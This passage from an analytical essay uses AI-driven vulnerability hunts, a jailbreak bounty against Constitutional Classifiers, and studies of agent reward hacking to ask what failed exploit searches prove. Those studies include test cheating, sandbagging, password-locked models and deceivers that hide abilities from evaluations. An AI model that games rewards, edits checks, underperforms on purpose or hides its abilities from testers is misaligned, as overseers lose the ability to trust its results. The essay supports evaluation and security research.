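At least eight of the curl flaws fixed in October must have been in the code scanned in May, because the project's public list shows that they affected the releases both before and after the scan. All eight were of low severity, and one, which could reveal a user's login details to a proxy server, dates from 2003. Some of the other flaws might have entered the code after the scan, since curl's developers make about ten changes a day.

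The May report said the scan covered "all minor protocols" and the full depth of the FTP code. A researcher at Aisle later found a memory error in the FTP code and a flaw in the code for TFTP, a minor protocol. Someone at Anthropic, working with Claude, found another memory error in the WebSocket code. The scan had therefore missed memory errors, which the report had described as absent.

SecurityWeek (2026) describes an even older flaw. For 25 years, curl could reuse a connection after an application had changed that connection's certificate settings. OSV's *CURL CVE 2026 8932*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the last affected version as 8.20.0, the release just before the scan. Aisle, which also found this flaw, told SecurityWeek it was not surprised that Mythos had found only one bug in such a well-searched program. Yet Aisle says one of its own audits found 24 curl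 vulnerabilities. Aisle sells this kind of search, but the curl project itself confirmed the flaws.

| Search of curl in 2026 | Reported | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos scan, May | 5 vulnerabilities | 1 |
| One engineer's week, early June | 22 issues | 1 at the time |
| One audit by Aisle | Not given | 24 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 vulnerabilities | 5 |

The engineer in the second row worked for Trail of Bits, a security company, in a collaboration with OpenAI. Stenberg (2026) presumed in his weekly email of 12 June that OpenAI's models had helped. That week's result was similar to the Mythos scan's, so the low count doesn't show that Mythos is weaker than other searchers. Short searches of curl may find little regardless of who runs them.

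OSS Scanner is a service from Anthropic that repeatedly searches important open-source projects. curl's team judged 36 of the scanner's 45 November findings to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. One finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The team confirmed five vulnerabilities, and would probably have confirmed more before it recently raised its standard for what counts as one. Findings in other projects were also overstated. Help Net Security reports that Mythos rated eight published flaws in those projects as critical, and that only one kept the rating after review.

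The same service led to the discovery of the worst curl flaw in years. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a memory error in curl's handling of HTTP/2, a version of the protocol that carries web pages. A malicious server could in principle use the error to run its own code on the user's machine, although Stenberg thinks a crash is far more likely. According to the May report, the scan covered HTTP/2, but the error may have entered the code afterward.

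curl's record therefore depends on what counts as a failure. It is poor if any vulnerability counts, because determined searchers kept finding them by the dozen. It is much better for serious ones, since the HTTP/2 error was only the third that the project had rated high since 2021. Stenberg also complains that many recent reports involve strange combinations of options that nobody would use in practice.

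### A flaw that lasted 27 years

OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security, and many firewalls and routers run it. In 1998, its developers added a feature that lets a computer tell the sender which pieces of a message have arrived. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos found a flaw in this code. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine over TCP, the internet's standard protocol, could crash it.

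The crash requires the code to find an incoming number both below one mark and above a higher one. This seemingly impossible result can occur because the code compares numbers by subtracting them, and the difference wraps around when they are far enough apart. A second mistake, harmless by itself, let a sender choose a number that far away. A reviewer who considered either mistake alone could reasonably decide that it didn't matter.

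Carlini and colleagues prompted Mythos with little more than an instruction to find a vulnerability, and ran it about a thousand times on OpenBSD. The search cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. They generally pointed each run at a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain bugs, so the search was far more thorough than a single pass over a whole program. This makes the comparison with curl's one scan unfair.

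Like the OpenBSD flaw, a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, shows why years are a poor measure of how hard people have searched. VentureBeat (2026) reports, citing Anthropic, that fuzzers had run the faulty code five million times without triggering the flaw. It appears only when one video frame has 65,536 slices, and ordinary video uses a handful. Fuzzers that vary ordinary files will almost never produce such a frame, however often they reach the faulty code. Someone reading the code can notice that the slice counter has no limit while the table that stores its values does. MIRI's dialogue also distinguished random inputs from an attacker who understands the program.

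It is less clear that finding these flaws required a model as capable as Mythos. According to VentureBeat, Aisle gave some of Anthropic's best-known examples to small, openly available models, and one with 5.1 billion parameters identified the core of the OpenBSD flaw. But explaining a flaw that someone else has already found is much easier than finding it in an entire operating system. If Aisle is right, the flaw went unfound for 27 years partly because nobody had used even a small model to examine that file.

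### The same flaws with a better searcher

The Firefox test separates a searcher's skill from its choice of where to look. Anthropic took 50 vulnerabilities in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, all fixed by Mozilla in the next version. It gave each model five attempts to write a working exploit for each vulnerability, or 250 attempts per model.

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, or in 72% of attempts, and got partway in another 29. Since each vulnerability could account for at most five successes, Mythos Preview must have exploited at least 37 of the 50 vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues confirm the counts, and Help Net Security gives the number of vulnerabilities and attempts.

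Opus 4.6 failed in 248 of 250 attempts because of its own limits, though someone could have concluded from that record that most of these flaws were nearly useless to an attacker. Results from Mythos, which arrived two months after Opus, showed that the same flaws had been exploitable all along.

The test is weaker evidence about the safety of Firefox itself, because each attempt started from a crash that somebody had already found, and the test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences. Anthropic designed and ran it, and nobody has independently repeated it. Carlini and colleagues report that, outside this test, Mythos combined four vulnerabilities to escape both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's, but they withheld the details because the flaws had not yet been fixed.

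### Flaws that Mythos could not exploit

Mythos found several flaws in the Linux kernel that allow writing outside the permitted memory, and an attacker could trigger many of them over a network. Even after several thousand scans, it could not turn any of them into a working remote attack. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences.

One such layer puts the kernel at a random place in memory each time the machine starts. An attacker who can overwrite memory then needs a second flaw that reveals where to write. When Mythos could already run programs on the machine, it did find such combinations, and in nearly a dozen cases it chained two to four flaws to take full control. An attacker on the network presumably has fewer ways to learn the kernel's location, which would help explain why the remote attacks failed.

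Layers protect only where they are in place. Mythos found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that let anyone on the internet take full control of a machine running its file-sharing service. Carlini and colleagues write that they might have judged the flaw harmless from the source code, because a standard check usually catches this kind of overflow. But the compiler had left that check out of the affected function, and FreeBSD doesn't randomize the kernel's location.

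In another test, Mythos found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps one cloud customer's programs separate from another's. A customer could use the error to crash the host machine. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos could not produce a working exploit, though VentureBeat describes the finding as an escape from the virtual machine.

They expect defences that rely mainly on making an attack tedious to weaken, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly and cheaply. They have more confidence in hard barriers, such as the randomized location or a rule that memory can be either writable or executable but never both. Their Linux results show that an attacker can still get past a hard barrier by using one more flaw. The failures come from about a month of testing by a small team, a short record compared with OpenBSD's 27 years.

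### Filters around a language model

Chatbot safeguards are different because they have to classify text by its meaning. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen what users ask and what the chatbot answers, mainly to block help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers' designers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are single approaches that defeat the safeguard across a wide range of forbidden questions.

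*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme for jailbreaking an early version of its classifiers. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. The full reward of $15,000 required one jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

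Anthropic then built a version that refused far fewer harmless requests and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. Together, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to pass eight levels. Four passed all eight, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

The two trials took similar amounts of effort, but the first version held and the second, which people could actually use, did not. The second version was less strict and the participants were different, so it is hard to say which change mattered more.

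Anthropic described a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in January 2026. Testers had spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. It refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests, so its robustness did not depend on refusing nearly everything. But 1,700 hours is still a short record, because a search of that length would probably find no universal jailbreak even at the public trial's rate of one in 3,700 hours.

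### Which records are likely to last

Searchers missed the OpenBSD flaw and the Firefox exploits because they were too weak or had not looked in the right way. A record of finding no exploits can end as soon as a better searcher arrives, and its length does little to predict when that will happen.

Layered defences, like those of Linux, should last longer because an attacker needs several flaws at once. But getting better at finding flaws also helps an attacker more against layered defences than against a single one. If an attack needs three independent flaws, a searcher that becomes five times more likely to find each one becomes 125 times more likely to find all three.

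Monitoring helps only if defenders can see the attempts. Anyone can search curl or OpenBSD for flaws on a private computer, and the maintainers will learn nothing until someone reports a flaw or uses it. Attempts against a hosted chatbot pass through the company's servers, so the company can notice a suspicious series of questions, block the account and retrain its filters. A safeguard that an unlimited search would eventually defeat may therefore hold up in use if the company spots the search in time.

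curl has relied mainly on repair. Most of its easy flaws are gone, but every recent release has contained others, some of them decades old, and the project has stayed fairly safe because people found and fixed them before they caused much known harm. That protects only users who update. Stenberg tells of a large US power company that found an old copy of curl's library, with several known vulnerabilities, on a Windows machine. The company asked curl's developers to update it, but they couldn't, because some other application had installed the file and only the maker of that application could safely replace it.

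## Telling inability, unwillingness and too little search apart

The OpenBSD flaw lasted 27 years because nobody had examined the right code closely enough. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly failed to exploit Firefox even though each attempt started from a known crash. Gemini 3.1 Pro understood the Wordle bug and went back to guessing. These are three different reasons for missing an exploit that exists:

- Inability means that the system can't carry out the exploit, even if someone explains it and asks for it.
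- Unwillingness means that the system could carry out the exploit and comes across it, but does something else. The word describes behaviour and makes no claim about what a model feels.
- Too little search means that the system could carry out the exploit and would use it, but never came across it.

There may also have been no exploit to find. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about when an exploit will turn up.

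| Explanation | A more capable model | A larger search budget | Permission, or more to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The exploit appears once the model is good enough | Little change | Little change |
| Unwillingness | Depends on how developers trained the new model | The exploit appears occasionally | The exploit becomes common |
| Too little search | The exploit may appear sooner | The exploit appears | Little change, unless the system also looks harder |
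| No exploit | No change | No change | No change |

Waiting for a better model is a poor test of why an earlier one failed, because the two usually differ in ability, training and search habits all at once. The Firefox comparison avoided part of this problem because neither model had to find the flaws first.

### A procedure

It is more informative to keep the system the same and change one thing at a time:

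1. Run the exploit by hand. If it earns no reward or doesn't get past the safeguard, there was nothing to miss.
2. Sample the system many more times. If the exploit appears, the original search was too small. If it doesn't, inability and unwillingness become more likely, but this step can't separate them.
3. Tell the system that the exploit exists, without saying whether it may use it. If it starts using the exploit, it had searched too little.
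4. Permit the exploit, or ask for it. If the system uses it only now, it was unwilling before. If it tries and fails, inability is more likely.
5. Fine-tune the system on a few examples of the exploit. Success shows that the system is able to carry it out, and failure is further evidence of inability.
6. Change the search or training algorithm, but keep the same permitted actions and a similar budget. If the new algorithm finds the exploit, the old one's search was the problem.
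7. Plant exploits that are known to work, and count how many the original search finds. If it misses most of them, its failure to find others means little.

Lyu and colleagues ran checks at both ends of this list. One of their judges, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 junk patterns on at most 0.4% of problems. Training against xVerify led to no exploitation, but there was almost nothing to exploit. They also built an obviously flawed judge that accepted any answer not in the required box. The policy was exploiting this judge by step 150, after about 300 rewards. Their training could therefore find an exploit when one was easy enough to reach.

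### How many samples are enough

If every attempt has the same probability p of producing the exploit, the chance of seeing it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000 has about a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, a 63% chance in 10,000, and a 95% chance in 30,000. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour with probability p takes about 3/p attempts. The attempts also have to involve some randomness, because a model that always picks its most likely next word gives the same answer to the same prompt every time.

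In practice, p varies between prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the prompt's elicitation probability. With one sample from each of n prompts, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The choice of prompts can therefore matter more than the number of samples. Suppose one prompt in a thousand produces the exploit 10% of the time and the others never do. The average is still one in 10,000. If a tester takes 30 samples from every prompt, the chance of seeing the exploit is about 96%. If the tester instead takes 300 samples from each of 100 randomly chosen prompts, the total number of samples is the same, but the chance falls to 10% because the tester will probably leave out the one prompt that produces the exploit.

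Jones and colleagues also estimated the risk from prompts that nobody has tried. They measured the elicitation probability of each prompt in a small set and tracked how the highest value grew with the size of the set. Each tenfold increase in prompts shrank the logarithm of the highest probability by roughly the same factor. For example, if the highest probability is 10^−6 among 100 prompts and 10^−5 among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a sixth. At that rate, the highest probability would be about 7 × 10^−5 among 10,000 prompts and 3 × 10^−4 among 100,000.

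One study used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But each forecast depends on the ten riskiest prompts in the smaller set, so an unlucky set can make it inaccurate. The study also mostly calculated the probability of a chosen output directly from the model, which works only if the tester already knows what to look for.

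### Telling, permitting and asking

Two models read the Wordle answer file only when the prompt gave its location, which is a clear case of too little search. Most experiments with agents don't separate inability, unwillingness and too little search this clearly.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents three prediction tasks with planted shortcuts. In one task, the agent predicts a number for each row of a table, and all rows from the same source (such as a user) share a hidden offset. The agent can estimate the offset by averaging that source's known values. This improves the public score but doesn't help on a hidden test set made up of new sources. Language-model judges classified 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking.

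The other 42.9% is not good evidence of restraint. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, 20.8%, but it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs, and its rate in the other 79 was 46.8%. In a task whose data contained no pattern to learn, the rate across all agents was only 16.3%, partly because the judges counted an agent that peeked at the answers only if its final solution relied on them.

Prasad and colleagues also checked whether agents knew what they were doing. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of the runs that both judges had classified as reward hacking. The check did not cover the clean runs, so it can't show how many of those agents noticed the shortcut and didn't use it.

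Half the runs included a rule against shortcuts. GPT-5.4's shortcut rate was 62.2% without the rule and 37.8% with it. The shortcuts worked equally well in both conditions, so unwillingness probably explains many of the runs in which it had the rule and took no shortcuts. But DeepSeek V4 Pro's shortcut rate was higher with the rule (59.4%) than without it (51.1%). The rule listed several kinds of shortcut, so it may have alerted some agents to them. This is a good reason to test the effect of telling a system about an exploit separately from the effect of changing its permissions.

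In a small preliminary test, the same researchers had agents train a language model to do well on a benchmark. The agents cheated in none of four runs when the prompt listed forbidden cheats and in four of five when it didn't. Some trained the model on the test questions. The runs used different models and time limits, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the agents were clearly able to cheat.

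Willingness can also change during a single task. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey et al., 2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity that tracks how badly a task is going. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, this activity rose over the turns before a model cheated. Reducing it moderately made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less, but reducing it further led the model to interpret failing tests as passing, so an intervention that suppresses cheating can also damage the model's judgement. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern distinguished cheating runs from honest successes but not from honest failures, so it can't fully explain why that model cheats.

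The higher exploit rates on Thaman's hard tasks also fit the idea that willingness depends on the situation. But for the two Claude models that started with an exploit rate of zero, neither increase is statistically significant by itself.

A model that stops refusing a task may still be unable to do it. *Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) found that, among coding models that no longer refused a forbidden task, one with 14 billion parameters succeeded 88–97% of the time and one with 3 billion only 25–48%.

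### Recovering hidden abilities

Elicitation is an effort to bring out abilities a model may have, by prompting, sampling or fine-tuning. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested elicitation on models whose hidden abilities they already knew. They trained each model to perform well only if the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password.

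In coding and maths, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability the model showed when given the password. A multiple-choice exam took a few hundred examples. Code critiques also improved quickly but stayed well below their quality with the password, probably because the model could not imitate the demonstrations well. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered less, no matter how many there were.

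Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers without demonstrating any. This recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and critiques. It worked much worse in maths, where the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at the problems and so gave few correct answers to reward. For the same reason, training doesn't reinforce an exploit with low exposure.

Some hidden abilities may be harder to recover. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. A model might also underperform deliberately, for example to avoid being trained on an ability, as *Exploration Hacking (2026)* describes. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging (2025)* warns that such a model's abilities may be harder to elicit than those of a model locked with a password.

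Fine-tuning is also harder to interpret when the hidden behaviour is an exploit. If a model can program after fine-tuning on one demonstration, it must already have had the ability, because one demonstration can't teach programming. But an exploit may be a single line of code, which one demonstration can teach in full. In Khalifa and colleagues' work, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to rewrite the checking function after seeing examples of hacks. This proves that it could carry out the exploit, but not that it knew the exploit beforehand.

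A fairer test would be to show the model one exploit and see whether it discovers another. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one subject could unlock its abilities in others, even when each subject had its own password, so this kind of transfer is possible.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can only establish a lower bound on what a model can do. On one security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of the memory errors of a common kind, which looked like inability. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding (the tools and instructions that surround it), and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several.

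They add that evaluators can't fine-tune a model on exploits that nobody knows. This is a serious problem for a claim that a model can't break a safeguard by any route. It matters less for a known exploit, because evaluators can train the model on working examples. If the model still fails after that, it is reasonable to conclude that it lacks the ability.

### Changing the algorithm and planting exploits

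A low hacking rate under a different training algorithm is informative only if the algorithm also learns the task. *Right in the Right Way (2026)* compared training methods on Countdown-Code. Methods that did not use the test result as a reward, such as fine-tuning on examples, led to little hacking but did not improve accuracy much either. Their low hacking rates are poor evidence that they search more safely, since the models had hardly learned to earn the reward by any means.

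Testers can measure the search itself by planting exploits and counting how many it finds. In each of 24 of their runs, Lyu and colleagues planted 14 junk patterns, 336 in total, and training exploited nine. That count makes the search look weaker than it was, because the judges rejected many of the patterns, and once one pattern had taken over, it crowded out the rest. A fair test would count only exploits that work, and testers would block each one after the search finds it and then run the search again.

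Planted exploits should also be about as hard to find as the natural ones, because a search that finds common exploits may still miss rare ones. Training exploited none of the 112 patterns that made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples, two of the 112 at 1.2%, and seven of the 112 at 4.0%.

### Where the explanations overlap

A model's trained unwillingness to do something can amount to a low probability of doing it. Suppose developers train a model to leave test files alone, and its probability of editing them falls to one in 100,000 per task. The chance of seeing at least one edit is then about 1% in 1,000 tasks and 95% in 300,000. If no edit appears in the 1,000 tasks, unwillingness and too little search are two descriptions of the same low probability.

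These explanations can be told apart only by changing the circumstances. If permission raises the probability of the exploit to one in two, calling the model unwilling is more useful, because a different prompt could undo the developers' work. If permission makes no difference but a hint does, the search was too small. The small maths policy almost never wrote a lone brace, but calling it unwilling adds nothing, since nobody had trained it to avoid braces.

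Inability can also be hard to distinguish from too little search. Opus 4.6 succeeded in two of its 250 attempts on Firefox. If every attempt had the same chance of success, about 370 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. But the two successes may have come from the easiest flaws, in which case more attempts might never produce an exploit for the hardest ones.

Each label in the table therefore applies only to the system, budget and prompt in that case. "Undetermined" means nobody has published a test that would separate the remaining explanations.

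| Case | Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert bug, canonical ES runs that missed it | Too little search | The same method and settings found it in another run |
| Q\*bert bug, deep Q-networks | Undetermined | Scores were low, but there is no published check of how the agents played |
| Hide-and-seek, box surfing | Too little search | Agents found it after more training |
| Minecraft phantom items, model trained on early-game videos | Undetermined | Another version used the glitch, and researchers could only guess why this one did not |
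| Junk answers, unseeded policy | Too little search | Lyu and colleagues counted 5 in 76,800 answers, and planting more led to exploitation |
| Junk answers, xVerify judge | No exploit among the 14 patterns | The judge accepted almost none of them |
| Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Too little search | Khalifa and colleagues saw 96% hacking after adding a few examples |
| Countdown-Code, Llama-3.1-8B | Undetermined | Hacking stayed near zero even after the examples |
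| Reward-model errors under a KL penalty | Unwillingness and too little search overlap | The penalty discourages the exploit and also keeps it rare |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Wordle bug | Unwillingness, in that run | It described the bug, ruled it out and went back to guessing |
| Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, Wordle answer file | Too little search | Both read the file every time once they knew where it was |
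| GPT-5, contradictory coding tests | Unwillingness, under strict instructions | Cheating fell from over 85% to 1% when the prompt changed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, standard tasks | Undetermined | Thaman's rates don't show whether they saw the exploits |
| BAITBENCH, clean runs | Mostly undetermined | Prasad and colleagues checked awareness only in exploiting runs |
| seL4, isolation between programs | No exploit, if the assumptions hold | Machine-checked proof |
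| OpenBSD crash | Too little search | Mythos found it in about a thousand runs |
| curl, scan in May 2026 | Too little search | Later searches found flaws in the same code |
| Firefox flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 | Inability, within 250 attempts | It succeeded only twice, while Mythos succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts from the same known crashes |
| Linux kernel, remote attack by Mythos | Undetermined | Mythos may have lacked the skill, or the defences may have left no way in |
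| Constitutional Classifiers, first trial | Undetermined | Nobody knows whether a universal jailbreak existed |

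## How much a failed search proves

Even when we know why a search missed an exploit, how much the miss should change our minds about the wider claim depends on how likely the search was to succeed if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. Few of the people who ran these searches measured either probability.

### Updating on a find and on a null result

Bayes' rule describes how to revise a belief in the light of evidence. In its odds form, it is

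odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 75%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain kind of training reliably finds exploits, and is about to try it on a task known to contain one. The researcher expects the training to find the exploit with 90% probability if it is reliable and 30% if it isn't, since an unreliable method sometimes succeeds by chance.

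| Result | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit found | 0.9/0.3 = 3 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| Null result (no exploit found) | 0.1/0.7 = 1/7 | 1 to 7 | 0.125 |

Before the run, the overall chance of a find is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The average of the two possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, is

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5,

which is where the researcher started. This is conservation of expected evidence, and it holds for any numbers, because

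P(H) = P(H | find) × P(find) + P(H | null) × P(null).

If a find would raise the probability of a hypothesis, a null result has to lower it.

The size of the drop depends on the search and on the starting belief. If the researcher had put the probability of a find at 0.35 under the hypothesis and 0.3 otherwise, a null result would lower the probability of the hypothesis only from 50% to 48%. With the original search, someone who starts at 90% will rise to 96% after a find and fall to 56% after a null result. A person who is nearly sure that optimizers find every flaw should therefore learn much more from a strong search that finds none than from one more exploit.

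### Evidence that seems to count both ways

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, named the law in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay on Read the Sequences. His main example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The court took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but it also took a good life as proof, because witches try to appear virtuous. It likewise treated both fear and calm in prison as proof of guilt.

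Anyone who attended a single witch trial would have heard only one half of each argument. Spee had seen enough trials to notice that no behaviour could have counted in a woman's favour. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions before an experiment. Someone who thinks a discovered exploit shows how dangerous optimization is should likewise decide beforehand what a run that turns up no exploit would show.

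A companion essay, *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, borrows a case from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In February 1942, Earl Warren, whom the essay describes as governor of California, testified at a congressional hearing about Japanese-Americans. A questioner pointed out that they had not yet committed any sabotage or espionage. Warren replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it convinced him that a hidden "Fifth Column" was waiting to strike all at once, as at Pearl Harbor. The United States later interned Japanese-Americans.

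Yudkowsky objects that an absence of sabotage is more likely if there is no Fifth Column than if there is one, even one that prefers to wait. The absence of sabotage should therefore have lowered Warren's estimate of the probability that a Fifth Column existed. It could not prove that there was none, and it might have been only weak evidence. Fossils form so rarely, for example, that a gap in the fossil record is only weak evidence that a species never lived. But evidence against a hypothesis, however weak, is not evidence for it.

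### When a null result makes the worst case more likely

*smoke without fire is scary*, a post on the forum LessWrong, seems to make Warren's mistake. It opens by claiming that if a model shows the precursors of deception, but researchers "suspiciously don't see deception itself", this is evidence for deception. The post is about models that might behave well in tests to pursue other goals later. It imagines a lab that tests models of increasing size for the abilities such deception would need. The scores rise with size but fall in the largest models, which may really be worse at deception or may be good enough at it to hide their abilities.

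A reader objected that the opening claim broke conservation of expected evidence, since finding deception would obviously be evidence for deception as well. Another replied that there were three possibilities to consider, not two. The model could be honest, it could be a clumsy deceiver that the test will catch, or it could be a skilled deceiver that the test will miss. If each starts with a probability of one third, the test leads to these beliefs:

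| | Honest | Clumsy deceiver | Skilled deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Test finds deception | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Test finds nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The null result rules out the clumsy deceiver and makes the other two possibilities more likely. The law still holds for each column. The test finds nothing two times in three, so the probability of a skilled deceiver averages 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3, the same as before the test. The law also holds for deception of either kind, whose probability starts at 2/3 and averages 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

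The objection was right about the sentence as written, because the null result lowered the chance of deception from 2/3 to 1/2. The reply was right that the chance of skilled deception, the most dangerous kind, went up. But honesty and skilled deception are still equally likely after the test, so the null result gives no reason to favor skilled deception. The post favors it because of a separate premise, that abilities rarely get worse as models get larger.

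The same thing happens with an imperfect test. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being honest, a 30% chance of being clumsily deceptive and a 10% chance of being skillfully deceptive. The test finds nothing in 95% of honest models, 20% of clumsy deceivers and 90% of skilled ones, which is 72% of the time overall. After a null result, the probabilities are 79%, 8% and 12.5%. The probability of any deception has fallen from 40% to 21%, but the probability of skilled deception has risen from 10% to 12.5%. In general, a null result makes a hypothesis more probable if the result is more likely under that hypothesis than it is overall. If the test did find deception, the probability of skilled deception would fall to 3.6%, so the average across both outcomes, weighted by how likely each is, remains 10%.

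These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Without them, nobody can measure how often a test misses a skilled deceiver.

*smoke without fire is scary* suggests ways to separate the two explanations. One is to impair a large model slightly, for example with random disturbances, and see whether its deception score rises. Damage should not improve an ability, so a rise would suggest that the model had been hiding it. Another is to compare models of many sizes. Models partway between being unable to deceive and deceiving perfectly should sometimes try and get caught, so a score that never rises at any size would be good evidence of honesty. The post concedes that a capable enough model could anticipate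 both tests. For such models, it recommends ignoring behavioural tests whatever they show. This gives every result a likelihood ratio of 1, which is consistent with the law, while distrusting only the reassuring results would violate it.

One commenter pointed out that Warren's argument might also have this form. If he thought a disorganized group would have committed small acts of sabotage by then, the quiet did make a disciplined group more likely. But it also made it more likely that there was no group at all, so it still wasn't an argument that a Fifth Column existed. On this reading, a few small acts of sabotage should have reassured Warren that no large coordinated attack was coming, and it is hard to imagine that they would have.

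The three-way version is useful for software. Suppose a program has a 10% chance of having no serious flaws, a 60% chance of having some that are easy to find, and a 30% chance of having only obscure ones. A search catches easy flaws 95% of the time and obscure ones 2% of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance of no serious flaws rises to 24%, but the chance of obscure flaws rises to 69%. The clean search is evidence that the program is safe against weak attackers, but it doesn't show that a much better attacker would find nothing.

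### What zero failures can rule out

So far, the probabilities of a find have been made-up numbers. When a search consists of many similar trials, it is possible to say something without them. If the trials are independent, setting the chance of no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% gives a failure rate of

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With no failures in n trials, any rate above 3/n would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a certain complication can't rule out a rate of 6%.

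For smaller samples, the exact 95% upper bound on the exploitation rate after n runs without exploitation is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Lyu and colleagues ran three controls without planted junk, and none led to exploitation. That result alone is compatible with an exploitation rate of up to 63%. The researchers got better evidence by counting how rarely the policy produced junk within each run.

Saying that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n requires a prior, a statement of how plausible each rate was before the trials. The 3/n limit alone does not support that claim, and it is not the most likely rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for stating a prior openly and using all available information, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". Priors meant to express ignorance can give different results. After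 100 clean trials, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of about 1%, and the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 0.5%.

According to the article, cautious limits can also lead people to make worse decisions later. For example, an engineer might have to choose between an old filter known to fail 2% of the time and a new one with no failures in 100 tests. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% for the new filter's failure rate, so an engineer who plans for that limit would keep the old filter, even if experience with similar filters made a rate of 0.1% far more plausible.

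### How long will a clean record last?

Software that has run for a long time without failing raises a slightly different question, which is how much longer it will last. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answered it for someone with no prior knowledge of the program:

1. Assume that failures come at a constant but unknown rate λ, so the chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt).
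2. Treat all values of λ as equally plausible at first.
3. After t₀ hours without failure, weight each value of λ by e^(−λt₀), the chance that it would have produced that record.
4. Average e^(−λt) using these weights. The chance of surviving another t hours comes out as t₀/(t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000.

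Aviation rules required some systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Without strong prior confidence in a system, an engineer would need to see it run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years on one machine, to give it even a 50% chance of lasting another billion. Stronger prior confidence shortens the test, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on that confidence. For example, a failure-free test of only 1,000 hours justifies a 50% chance of lasting a million hours only if the engineer essentially believed the system would last that long before testing it.

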